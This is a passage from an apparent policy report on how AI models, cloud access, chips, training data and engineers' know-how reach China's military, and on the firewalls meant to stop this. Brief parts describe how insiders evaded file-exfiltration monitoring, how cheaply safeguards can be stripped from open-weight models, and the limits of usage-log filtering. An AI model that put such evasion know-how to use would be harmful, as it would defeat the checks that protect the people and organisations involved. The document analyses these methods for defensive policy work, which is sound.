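On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities in the MiraclePlus group, which invests in Chinese start-ups. The sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets and doesn't require a military connection. China Money Network's report on the sanctions repeated the January espionage verdict without mentioning that the judge had overturned it, so a partner check based on that report would record a conviction that no longer exists.

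| Case | Route | Who received the know-how | Military recipient shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang to Samsung | Hiring away | A commercial rival | No |
| Liang to SMIC | Hiring away | A partly state-owned chip maker | The US government alleges military ties; SMIC denies them |
| Samsung notebook to CXMT | Insider theft and hiring away | A chip maker with local-government investors | No |
| Chung | Insider theft | AVIC | Yes, but no weapon traced to the documents |
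| Ding | Insider theft | His own start-up | No |

Conviction counts are therefore a poor measure of military leaks, and they also depend on whether defendants will come to court. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of obtaining trade secrets for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concluded that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. The American who sold Pangang the secrets was sentenced to 15 years in 2014. Although that case involved a state recipient and a conviction for economic espionage, the secrets were not for military technology.

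### Counting moves between civilian and defence work

A count of all moves would be more useful than a handful of trials, but few researchers have attempted one. *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2021) uses LinkedIn job histories to study how knowledge leaves defence firms with their employees. Civilian partners worry about moves into defence firms, which the same kind of data could reveal. But people who do classified work have reason to leave it off a public profile, and a profile names the employer without showing whether the person worked on an airliner or a fighter.

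The same researchers also looked for ideas moving between civilian and defence work. Patents list the earlier patents they build on, so a defence patent that cites a civilian one is evidence that civilian knowledge has entered defence work. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) maps these citations for AI patents in Europe and in Germany, and finds little diffusion between the two sectors. This may understate leaks, because armed forces keep many inventions secret, much AI work is never patented, and citations do not record what engineers remember. The result also covers only Europe, where the two sectors may be further apart than in China.

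Chinese universities provide clearer evidence because they publish where their graduates go. The Seven Sons of National Defence are seven nominally civilian universities under China's industry ministry that train much of the defence workforce. When the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched its university tracker in 2019, it reported that more than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30 per cent of those who found jobs. A doctoral student who comes to a foreign laboratory from one of these schools therefore has a substantial chance of a later defence career, though most graduates do something else.

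ASPI's Alex Joske also estimated, in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 of its own scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. Joint papers by PLA and foreign scientists rose from 95 in 2007 to 734 in 2017. Almost all the scientists sent abroad went home on time, and some had hidden their military affiliation from their hosts by naming institutes that did not exist or served as cover. This route has the best evidence of a military recipient, because the people who learned were military staff, but the evidence doesn't show what they did with the knowledge.

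### European-Chinese papers on AI

*AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, identified 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in Europe and one in mainland China or Hong Kong. British institutions took part in about 47 per cent of them and German ones in about 12 per cent. Such papers rose from 11 per cent of Britain's AI research output in 2017 to 21 per cent in 2021. Only about half of the papers disclosed who funded them, and 80 per cent of those that did had Chinese funding. Seven named a Chinese program for basic defence research as a funder.

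Of the total, 16,386 papers had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. That is 44 per cent, which MERICS describes as roughly half. The count is based on the co-author's institution, so it can include papers on harmless subjects. Many of the joint papers with these universities were about medicine or the environment.

MERICS looked for worrying papers by searching for keywords linked to biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses, then checking which of those papers involved institutions with a record in the same field. One 2022 paper had an author at the German armed forces' university in Munich and others at the PLA Information Engineering University. It used machine learning to extract data from aerial and satellite images, a step also required for automated targeting. The published text doesn't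 include how many of the 16,386 papers the search caught.

The method can miss useful papers and count less useful ones. A paper on a new technique for recognising objects may contain none of the keywords and still be more useful to the PLA than one that mentions missiles. MERICS also left Tsinghua University out of its list of risky partners, although Tsinghua does important military AI research. PLA engineers can read any published paper without a co-author, so what joint research adds is the know-how gained by working together. A count of papers can indicate where people gained that know-how, but not how much they gained.

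In 1997 the French institute INRIA and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded LIAMA, a long-running joint laboratory, to help China develop its AI research. At its peak it linked 18 laboratories, and Airbus and one of the Seven Sons, Northwestern Polytechnical University, joined later. The Institute of Automation is now among the world's best in AI. It also works closely with the police and holds patents on drone clustering (see the patent search in the section on partner checks). LIAMA was not solely responsible for these outcomes, and European scientists learned from the collaboration too.

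### Microsoft Research Asia

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that staff at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, had written three AI papers in 2018 with researchers affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology. The university answers to China's top military body. One paper described a way to reconstruct a person's surroundings from an image of their face. Outside experts said the work could be used for surveillance. Microsoft said the research followed its principles, complied with American and local law, and was public so that everyone could benefit.

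That defence is reasonable for the papers, but it doesn't cover what the military co-authors learned by working with one of the best AI groups in the world. According to a Chinese report that MERICS cites, the laboratory stopped hiring students from the Seven Sons and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in April 2022.

A 2023 Brookings paper made the opposite argument with a thought experiment. If Microsoft had closed the laboratory before its researchers published what became a breakthrough in machine learning, the Chinese state or even its military might have had the technique first. The example is a fair reminder that Chinese researchers may keep working after a foreign employer leaves. But it depends on the researchers taking an unpublished result to an organisation that would keep it secret, when most of them could also have joined a company that published.

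### American public money

The US House committee on China has done similar counts for taxpayer-funded American research. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), written with the House education committee, found about 8,800 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of those had co-authors with direct ties to China's defence research and industry. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) found more than 1,400 such papers in the two years to June 2025, over 800 of them with Chinese defence entities. *Containment Breach*, published in December 2025, did the same for the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and found about 4,300 papers, roughly half with partners linked to China's military or defence industry.

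The defence-linked share rose from under a quarter in the first Pentagon count to over half in the second. The rise might reflect more military collaboration or a broader list of defence-linked institutions. The CSET contract data suggest that most large Chinese engineering universities do some defence work, so any large sample of joint papers will include many of them. The committee's strongest point is that the Pentagon pays for research it thinks the military may need, so a Chinese defence university that helps with it learns about problems an American armed service has already judged important.

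At the committee's hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed academic collaboration alongside hacking and spying as ways China had obtained American secrets (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). John Yang, who leads a civil-rights group, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". A firewall's precision depends mainly on whether it sorts people by what they can access, whom they work for or where they come from.

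### Deemed-export rules and technology control plans

Under the American deemed-export rule, the Commerce Department treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The technology and the country together determine whether the release needs a licence. Employers applying for certain skilled-worker visas must state whether the worker's job will require one.

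The rule has large gaps by design. It exempts American citizens, permanent residents and refugees, so it would not have applied to Chung, who had become a citizen decades earlier. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy conditions. Most university AI research qualifies. MERICS found a similar exemption for basic research in EU law, and EU controls on AI mostly cover hardware. A compliance officer at one European university told MERICS that scientists there routinely did "clearly dual-use" work with military-linked Chinese partners, most of which was not basic research. The national authority had stopped one such project with a Chinese defence university, although the AI software involved was not on any control list.

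When a project involves controlled technology, the usual firewall is a technology control plan, which lists the controlled items, the rooms and computers that hold them, and the people allowed to use them. The plan normally requires locked storage, separate accounts, training and a signed statement from each participant, and it names someone to check compliance. Auditors of a joint laboratory can also compare the plan with the access log and ask about anyone who appears only in the log.

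John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma devices. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student use restricted data, although the university's export-control officer had warned him, and he took project files to China. In 2009 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. The university's controls failed because they depended on the cooperation of Roth, who ran the laboratory. They would have been harder to ignore if a second person had been in charge of access, preferably someone whose career didn't depend on the project leader.

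Monitoring has trouble catching a determined insider. According to the indictment, Ding pasted Google's material into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which kept it from looking like a copy of the originals. The Samsung employee copied information by hand. Both got around systems that watched for files leaving, which suggests that tests of monitoring should include staged breaches of these kinds. No public study compares breaches in laboratories with and without control plans, so the case for such plans rests on reasoning and on prosecutions like Roth's.

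### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period delays a move until what the person knows is less valuable. Liang's case shows the weakness of defining it by employer. His agreement covered competitors but not universities, so it did not stop him from taking a university post, and he was teaching Samsung's people before the two years were up. A better clause would cover affiliates, teaching and consulting, and would require the former employee to report new posts during the period. It would also have to be enforceable. California and some other places refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements, and courts elsewhere often expect the employer to pay for the time.

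A two-year restriction on departing staff may also be too short to protect know-how. Liang urged Samsung to skip a chip generation more than two years after he left TSMC, and his advice was still very valuable. A partner's seconded staff remain its employees, so any restriction on them has to be in the partnership agreement. GE could have asked AVIC for such a term.

Taiwan moved from contracts to criminal law in 2022, when it amended its National Security Act to make it an offence to take trade secrets in core technologies for use abroad. Prosecutors first applied the amendment to semiconductors in 2025, over a leak of TSMC's 2 nm process, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former TSMC Vice President Suspected of Leaking Secrets During Move to Intel*. TrendForce reported that they indicted three engineers and sought sentences of 7 to 14 years. One former TSMC employee in the case had gone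 to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment, so a firewall that covers only moves to rivals would miss this route. Severe sentences may deter theft, but they don't stop engineers from taking what they remember to a new employer.

### Barring military-linked students

Since June 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The rule, Presidential Proclamation 10043, exempts undergraduates. Within about three months the government had revoked more than 1,000 visas. It has not published the list of institutions.

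CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule would block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year from starting American graduate programs in science and engineering, about a fifth of the total. Its effect on the PLA is harder to judge. If the ASPI figure for the Seven Sons held for everyone the rule blocked, about 70 per cent of them would not have gone into defence research anyway, and the rest could study in another country or at home.

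The effect of a ban also depends on whether graduates stay. CSET found that about 90 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in early 2017. In Germany, a study that MERICS cites found that as many as 70 per cent of AI experts with a Chinese first degree left after their doctorate. The same ban would therefore deprive the United States of more future workers than Germany, and prevent fewer returns to China. Neither figure is specific to students from military-linked universities, who may return more often. A narrower rule could refuse serving PLA officers, whose return is nearly certain, and require an access plan for other students in sensitive laboratories.

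### Civil clauses

Some German universities restrict the purpose of research instead of the people who do it, through civil clauses that commit them to peaceful or civilian research. The Technical University of Berlin adopted the first in 1946, after its predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket, and more than 70 German universities and research institutes now have one. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of these clauses and argues that they should be kept because they build trust between countries and give a German institute one standard for partners in China, Israel, Turkey or the United States. Riebe, a co-author, also worked on the LinkedIn and patent studies.

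German science bodies have pointed to legal doubts about whether some civil clauses, depending on their wording, conflict with the constitution's protection of academic freedom. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that pushes universities to work with the armed forces and bans civil clauses. Bavaria's Technical University of Munich had 1,348 AI papers with Chinese co-authors in the MERICS data, more than twice as many as any other German university. Other institutions have adopted civil clauses, as the Academy of Media Arts Cologne did in 2024.

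A civil clause is a weak firewall against leaks because it governs only what the German researchers intend. A joint project on image recognition can be sincerely civilian on their side while a co-author from a defence university takes the method home. The clause would stop the German university from accepting a weapons contract, which is mainly what its supporters want, but to stop leaks it would also need a rule about partners. The ethical charter of the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium comes closer to such a rule. Since December 2024 the university has reviewed international collaborations, and it reportedly blocks or ends those with dual-use potential that include partners in countries it considers problematic, currently Iran, Israel and Russia. Altmann and colleagues do not report how often civil clauses have stopped projects, and a breach rate would be hard to establish because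 many clauses are voluntary declarations.

### The China Initiative

The harm done by a badly targeted firewall is easier to document. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, but it increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and roughly a quarter had been convicted. Some of the others were in China, out of reach, so the low conviction rate does not mean the rest were innocent.

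Several of the academics should not have been prosecuted. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022. An appeals court did not overturn the last conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, until 2024. None of the three was charged with passing secrets.

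In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also tracked authors' addresses on published papers and found that moves from the United States to China had been rising steadily since before the China Initiative. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared more than 113,000 American life scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. The productivity of those with Chinese collaborators fell relative to that of scientists with other foreign collaborators, especially after accounting for citations. Pandemic travel limits could explain some of the gap, since China's were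 unusually strict.

Scientists who leave take their tacit knowledge with them, so pressure meant to stop transfers to China can lead to a transfer. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who made tiny electronic probes for the brain, was the best-known person convicted under the initiative. A jury found in 2021 that he had lied about his links to a Chinese talent program and hidden income from it, though prosecutors never accused him of handing over secrets. By 2025 he was running a brain-interface laboratory in Shenzhen.

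## Models, cloud services, chips and training data

Much of what AI companies produce can reach a military program more easily than an engineer's know-how, which moves only when the engineer changes jobs or returns home. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them in minutes, and a cloud customer can use a model for years without seeing the computers that run it. The table lists five channels and the main control on military use of each.

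| Channel | What crosses | Does the recipient need a partner? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Trained parameters | No | Licence terms |
| Cloud and model services | Computing time, a model's answers | Yes, a provider or reseller | Customer checks and usage logs |
| Technical help | Engineering know-how | Yes | The supplier's own approval process |
| Chips | Hardware | Yes, a seller, reseller or manufacturer | Export licences |
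| Training data | Datasets, exercises, experts' judgement | Yes, a data vendor | Contract terms |

Military use is easier to show in some channels than in others. Military researchers have described a tool they built with Meta's Llama models. For cloud services and training data, most of the published evidence only identifies a customer that American officials distrust, without showing military use.

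### Llama and the limits of a licence

In June 2024, a Chinese team that included researchers from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot built from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets people download. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter version further on military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that ChatBIT beat some models about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether any unit used the tool. James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters reported on the paper in November 2024. In another paper, two researchers from the aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

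The papers show military development but not deployment. Llama 2's terms prohibited military use, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, so this was a diversion of the model.

Meta also doubted that ChatBIT mattered. Joelle Pineau, who then led Meta's AI research, called the model's 100,000 military dialogue records a drop in the ocean compared with what large models learn from. That understates what the team had, because Llama already supplied general language ability, and adapting a finished model takes far less data than building one. Meta's better argument was that a single outdated American model was irrelevant next to China's own investment in AI. Chinese developers had released open-weight models of about the same size in 2023, and by 2025 Chinese models could almost fully replace Llama for the PLA, whose buyers were asking for DeepSeek and Qwen by name.

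A licence works through the threat of losing access or being sued. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it and demand that they delete the model, but it cannot check whether a PLA institute has done so, and any copy the institute keeps will still work. Meta also has to find out about the breach, which was easy with ChatBIT because its developers published a paper. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee warned in a joint report in November 2026 that someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products that do not disclose its origin.

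The committees also estimated that users could remove the safeguards from a new open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. American open-weight models probably have the same weakness. Training a model to refuse military questions would therefore do little to stop a military laboratory that had the model's parameters.

Licence terms have more force over a company with customers or property abroad, because it has something to lose in court. They are also useful when a developer gives a named partner early access to a model. The partner can agree to record every version it makes, accept audits and pass the same limits on to its own customers. A developer that wants more control has to keep the model's parameters private and sell access, but civilian researchers then also lose the benefits of an open model.

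American export law generally does not cover published software, so it does not restrict most of these transfers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, does not require a partner's consent.

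### ByteDance's route to OpenAI's models

Selling access to a model should give its developer more control than publishing the parameters, but only if the developer decides who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic decline to sell their models to companies in China because they fear intellectual-property theft and harmful use. But Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and it sets its own policy on China.

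ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. The Chinese companies Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent are also significant buyers.

In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend roughly $500 million more, again mainly on OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months that Chinese firms were distilling its models. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) noted that The Information had not reported any distillation by ByteDance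 itself.

The House China committee asked Microsoft for a briefing the same day. In *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, called it unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts to "arm" a firm that works closely with the Communist Party. He gave no example of ByteDance supplying the PLA or using OpenAI's models for military work. On 19 November, 吕 (2026) reported in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* that Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as software development. At that time, the two companies had not yet finished the deal for an additional $500 million in cloud services.

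On this evidence, military use is presumed. Microsoft's partnership with Tencent is harder to defend, because the Pentagon put Tencent on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech, cozying up to Trump, holds on to Chinese military ties* reports that Microsoft also partners with Quectel, which the Pentagon also lists, and with a subsidiary of a construction group that has helped militarise the South China Sea. Neither of these two partnerships is evidence that Microsoft's technology reached a weapon.

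The dispute shows how a firewall can fail without anybody breaking it. OpenAI's refusal binds only OpenAI, and ByteDance buys the same models from an OpenAI partner that holds the resale rights. In the four-factor estimate from the section on measurement, that is backfill of close to 100 per cent. A developer that cares who uses its models has to write its limits on countries and customers into the resale agreement when it grants the rights, because it can't impose them later.

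### The Azure that a Chinese company runs

Microsoft serves Chinese customers through its worldwide Azure service, which runs in data centres that Microsoft controls, and through a separate Azure inside mainland China. The Chinese data-centre company 21Vianet has operated the mainland service with Microsoft's technology since 2014, because Chinese law keeps foreign companies from running public cloud services there directly. Customers of that service sign with 21Vianet, and their data stays in China.

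When OpenAI cut off its own service to users in China in July 2024, Microsoft said that nothing had changed for Azure customers and that eligible Chinese customers used OpenAI's models in Azure regions outside China. If the ByteDance contract works the same way, Microsoft holds the records of ByteDance's use of the models and can end its access.

The service that 21Vianet runs offers much less control. In its published descriptions, Microsoft promises that its staff can reach customers' data only under 21Vianet's supervision, for example to fix a fault. This protects a Chinese hospital's records from an American company and the American courts. It also keeps Microsoft from seeing whether a customer is doing military work, and leaves the checking to a company that has to obey Chinese law. There is no public count of customers that 21Vianet has turned away for military ties. Anyone auditing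 this kind of cloud partnership should first find out who can read the logs.

### Customer checks

A customer check is much like the partner check described earlier, but it also covers what the customer will use the service for. A cloud provider may have to check thousands of customers a month, so software handles most of the checks and staff review only the doubtful cases.

Quick checks on buyers can miss who owns them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. An address check would have cleared both. CBS described this as potential Chinese access to the chips and did not show military use. Since September 2025, Anthropic has used a stricter test, refusing companies that are more than half owned by entities from countries it does not serve, wherever the companies operate.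 A firm in which Chinese investors had a 46 per cent stake and control would still pass.

The United States has regulated cloud providers less strictly than chip sellers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training the most capable models. The House China committee's November 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, recommended passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate cloud access much as it regulates physical exports, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

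The administration has since tightened the rules on chips. Since 16 November 2026, data-centre operators in countries including Singapore and Malaysia have needed a licence for advanced AI chips. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms that rent such chips remotely. Within about a day, banks paused a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that wanted Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that ByteDance would use. Aolani said it was working to deliver the project while complying with the rule. Because the rule covers hardware, it may not stop a Chinese firm from buying a model's answers from Microsoft.

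### Usage logs

Once a customer has access, the provider can check its activity in usage logs. Account records cover who connected, when, from where, which model they used and how much. Content records contain the questions and answers. For example, a provider can learn from account records that a supposed games company sends most of its traffic from a city with a large naval base, but it needs content records to learn that the company is asking about sonar.

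Customers have good reasons to object to content checks, since their prompts may include trade secrets or patients' details. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 2025, its OpenAI service stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers could opt out. Large customers are more likely to get such exemptions, so the provider may have the least access to the accounts it most wants to check. When approving a partnership, the provider can grant an exemption on the condition that an outside auditor reads a sample under a confidentiality agreement and tells the provider only about breaches.

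Content checks have caught users that account checks missed. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. But Reuters read papers and patents to find Chinese military researchers who had used American models, and providers could do the same.

The main difficulty is the volume of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer sends 10 million requests a day, of which 100 concern weapons. An automatic filter that catches half of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will flag about 10,050 requests, only 50 of which concern weapons. A reviewer who reads 200 of the flagged requests will on average find one. That may be enough, since a single clear request can justify a closer look at the account, but a reviewer who finds nothing in one day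 has learned very little.

A provider's logs also cover only its direct customers. If ByteDance built a product on OpenAI's models and a military unit used it, Microsoft would see only ByteDance in its logs. The remedy is a contract term that requires the customer to impose the same limits on its own customers and to identify any government users.

### Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek

Chip makers also transfer capabilities by helping important customers get the most from their hardware. In a January 2026 letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) described Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quoted an internal record the committee had obtained, which credited DeepSeek's R1 model to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". The hardware was the H800,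 a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits before Washington tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek as a product that businesses could run on its chips.

DeepSeek learned how to train a strong model with less computing power, a skill that outlasts any one chip. Nvidia also learned from the relationship. It told the House Select Committee on China that the purpose was to "promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products, according to the committee's *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026).

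The committee accepted that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian laboratory at the time. It was on no American blacklist, there was no public sign that it was a military contractor, and Nvidia gave it the standard support for a legitimate commercial partner. DeepSeek would therefore have passed an initial check, as Dynex would have.

Nvidia's own records support the committee's claim that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek, and PLA tenders (discussed in the section on partner checks) support the claim that military buyers wanted DeepSeek's models. The committee's inference that Nvidia's help strengthened the PLA has weaker support. It is plausible, because a better model benefits every user, but nobody has measured how much of the gain came from Nvidia. The PLA's contractors also had no need to deal with Nvidia, since DeepSeek publishes its models. No authority has publicly disputed that the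 engineers stayed within export law, and if they did, the case is lawful spillover.

In a reply carried by SpaceDaily, an Nvidia spokesperson said that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for its military to depend on American technology. The argument that China could use domestic chips instead does not address what the engineers taught. Procurement records also weaken it. Researchers at the data firm WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 military procurement records and found that the PLA had tried to acquire Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips hundreds of times between 2019 and 2025.

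Export rules cover this kind of help mainly when the supplier knows what it is for. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies might need a licence to support the training of an AI model if they knew that it was meant for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. Help for a commercial laboratory with no known military customers would not meet that test. A company can set stricter rules for itself, such as requiring a second approval before engineers do custom work for a Chinese developer and repeating the partner check every few months while the work lasts. A second check on DeepSeek in the spring of 2025 would have found the tenders.

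### Resellers and buyers without names

Most buyers of Nvidia chips in China buy from distributors, server makers and resellers rather than from Nvidia, which names more than 120 of these companies as partners on its website. In July 2026 The Wire China compared that list with WireScreen's procurement records and found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List or others tied to the defence sector. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons universities, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors and a PLA unit.

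The contracts averaged about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. One partner, Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), won more than 7 million yuan of work from four of the Seven Sons. Its largest bid, worth 3.25 million yuan, was for servers with chips that matched Nvidia's specifications. Another partner, Shanghai Pusai, had 13 employees when it won a 90,000-yuan bid to supply a workstation to a PLA unit under the Academy of Military Sciences.

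A contract award doesn't prove that the goods arrived, and some deals may not have involved Nvidia products, although some tenders asked for them by name or specification. Some sales would also have been legal. Export controls have never covered Nvidia's weaker hardware, and companies in China may sell certain products to listed universities if the goods were made abroad and contain little controlled content. CSET estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for China. A given contract could therefore involve diversion of controlled products, a legal sale of Nvidia hardware or another company's computers, and an invoice is needed to tell which.

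Some buyers were unnamed in the public data. Officials generally conceal a purchaser's name when it is a sensitive state body, so The Wire China counted these buyers along with the listed ones. A supplier can't use a customer list to screen a reseller that sells to unnamed buyers. It could require the buyer's name before shipping and refuse the sale if the reseller won't or legally can't give it, but it would lose some legitimate sales to secretive civilian agencies.

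Nvidia attaches conditions to resale. SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller, posted a letter in which an Nvidia executive authorised it to sell data-centre products, with limits on where they could go, who could use them and for what. The same web page listed two state groups that make missiles as SinoInfo partners. Shandong Yiran, which had won a contract with the PLA's Naval Aviation University, told The Wire China that none of its military deals included Nvidia products and that it had signed agreements not to sell them to blacklisted customers. It is unclear how Nvidia checks compliance. The company did not answer questions about vetting, and a spokesperson said only that companies were free to join the partner network and that joining did not mean they received products.

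A few hours of searching public records would have raised questions about some of Nvidia's partners. Changkuai, a partner founded in 2023, has a website registered to Hygon, a processor company that grew out of AMD's venture and has been on the Entity List since 2019. Three inventors on Changkuai's patents share names with inventors on patents from Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder. These links do not prove that Changkuai passes Nvidia's chips to either company, but they are a good reason to ask Changkuai whether it does.

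Larger cases are still open. In November 2026, 15 security and AI specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that those customers were illegally sending chips to China, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed, a data-centre business in Singapore, in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reported no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Proving smuggling in such cases would not establish how the buyers used the chips. The House China committee's *Buy What It Can* report treats smuggled chips as part of a military build-up, but Chinese internet companies want the same chips.

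### The dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die, the piece of silicon inside a chip's package, made by TSMC. TSMC had said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American rules barred it from doing so without a licence. TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

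Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Reuters reported the next month that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

This is the best-documented diversion in any of the five channels because investigators had the physical chip. It shows that a restricted company received restricted goods, but it doesn't establish military use, because Huawei sells Ascend processors to many commercial customers. The American case that Huawei helps the PLA rests on other evidence.

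TSMC's customer check presumably cleared Sophgo, which was on no blacklist when it placed its order. But a chip manufacturer receives the customer's complete design, which gives it information a cloud provider usually lacks. Comparing large AI designs with the products of restricted companies could have flagged the order before production. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule uses a cruder version of this check. It requires manufacturers to presume that a chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted packaging company confirms that it has too few transistors. A shell company that passes an identity check would find it much harder to disguise a very large processor as a small one.

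### Training data from the Pentagon's vendors

Data vendors hire doctors, programmers, lawyers and other experts to write questions, grade answers and build exercises for training AI models. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes these datasets as a major reason models keep improving. The datasets transfer some tacit knowledge that people have written down, such as how an experienced engineer recognises a bad design.

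On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got this third-hand estimate from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. The estimate covers many kinds of data work. Some vendors sell Chinese laboratories simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score, but there is no separate estimate for those, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). By comparison, Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, put spending by each leading AI laboratory at roughly $1 billion a year.

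*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), published in the New York Post on 30 August, named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors reported to have worked for Chinese laboratories. It quoted the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, who accused such companies of selling American expertise to firms tied to the Chinese military. None of the four replied to the Post. Surge AI had held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won an American government contract in July, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), which cited Forbes. The public reporting doesn't establish that all four worked for the Pentagon.

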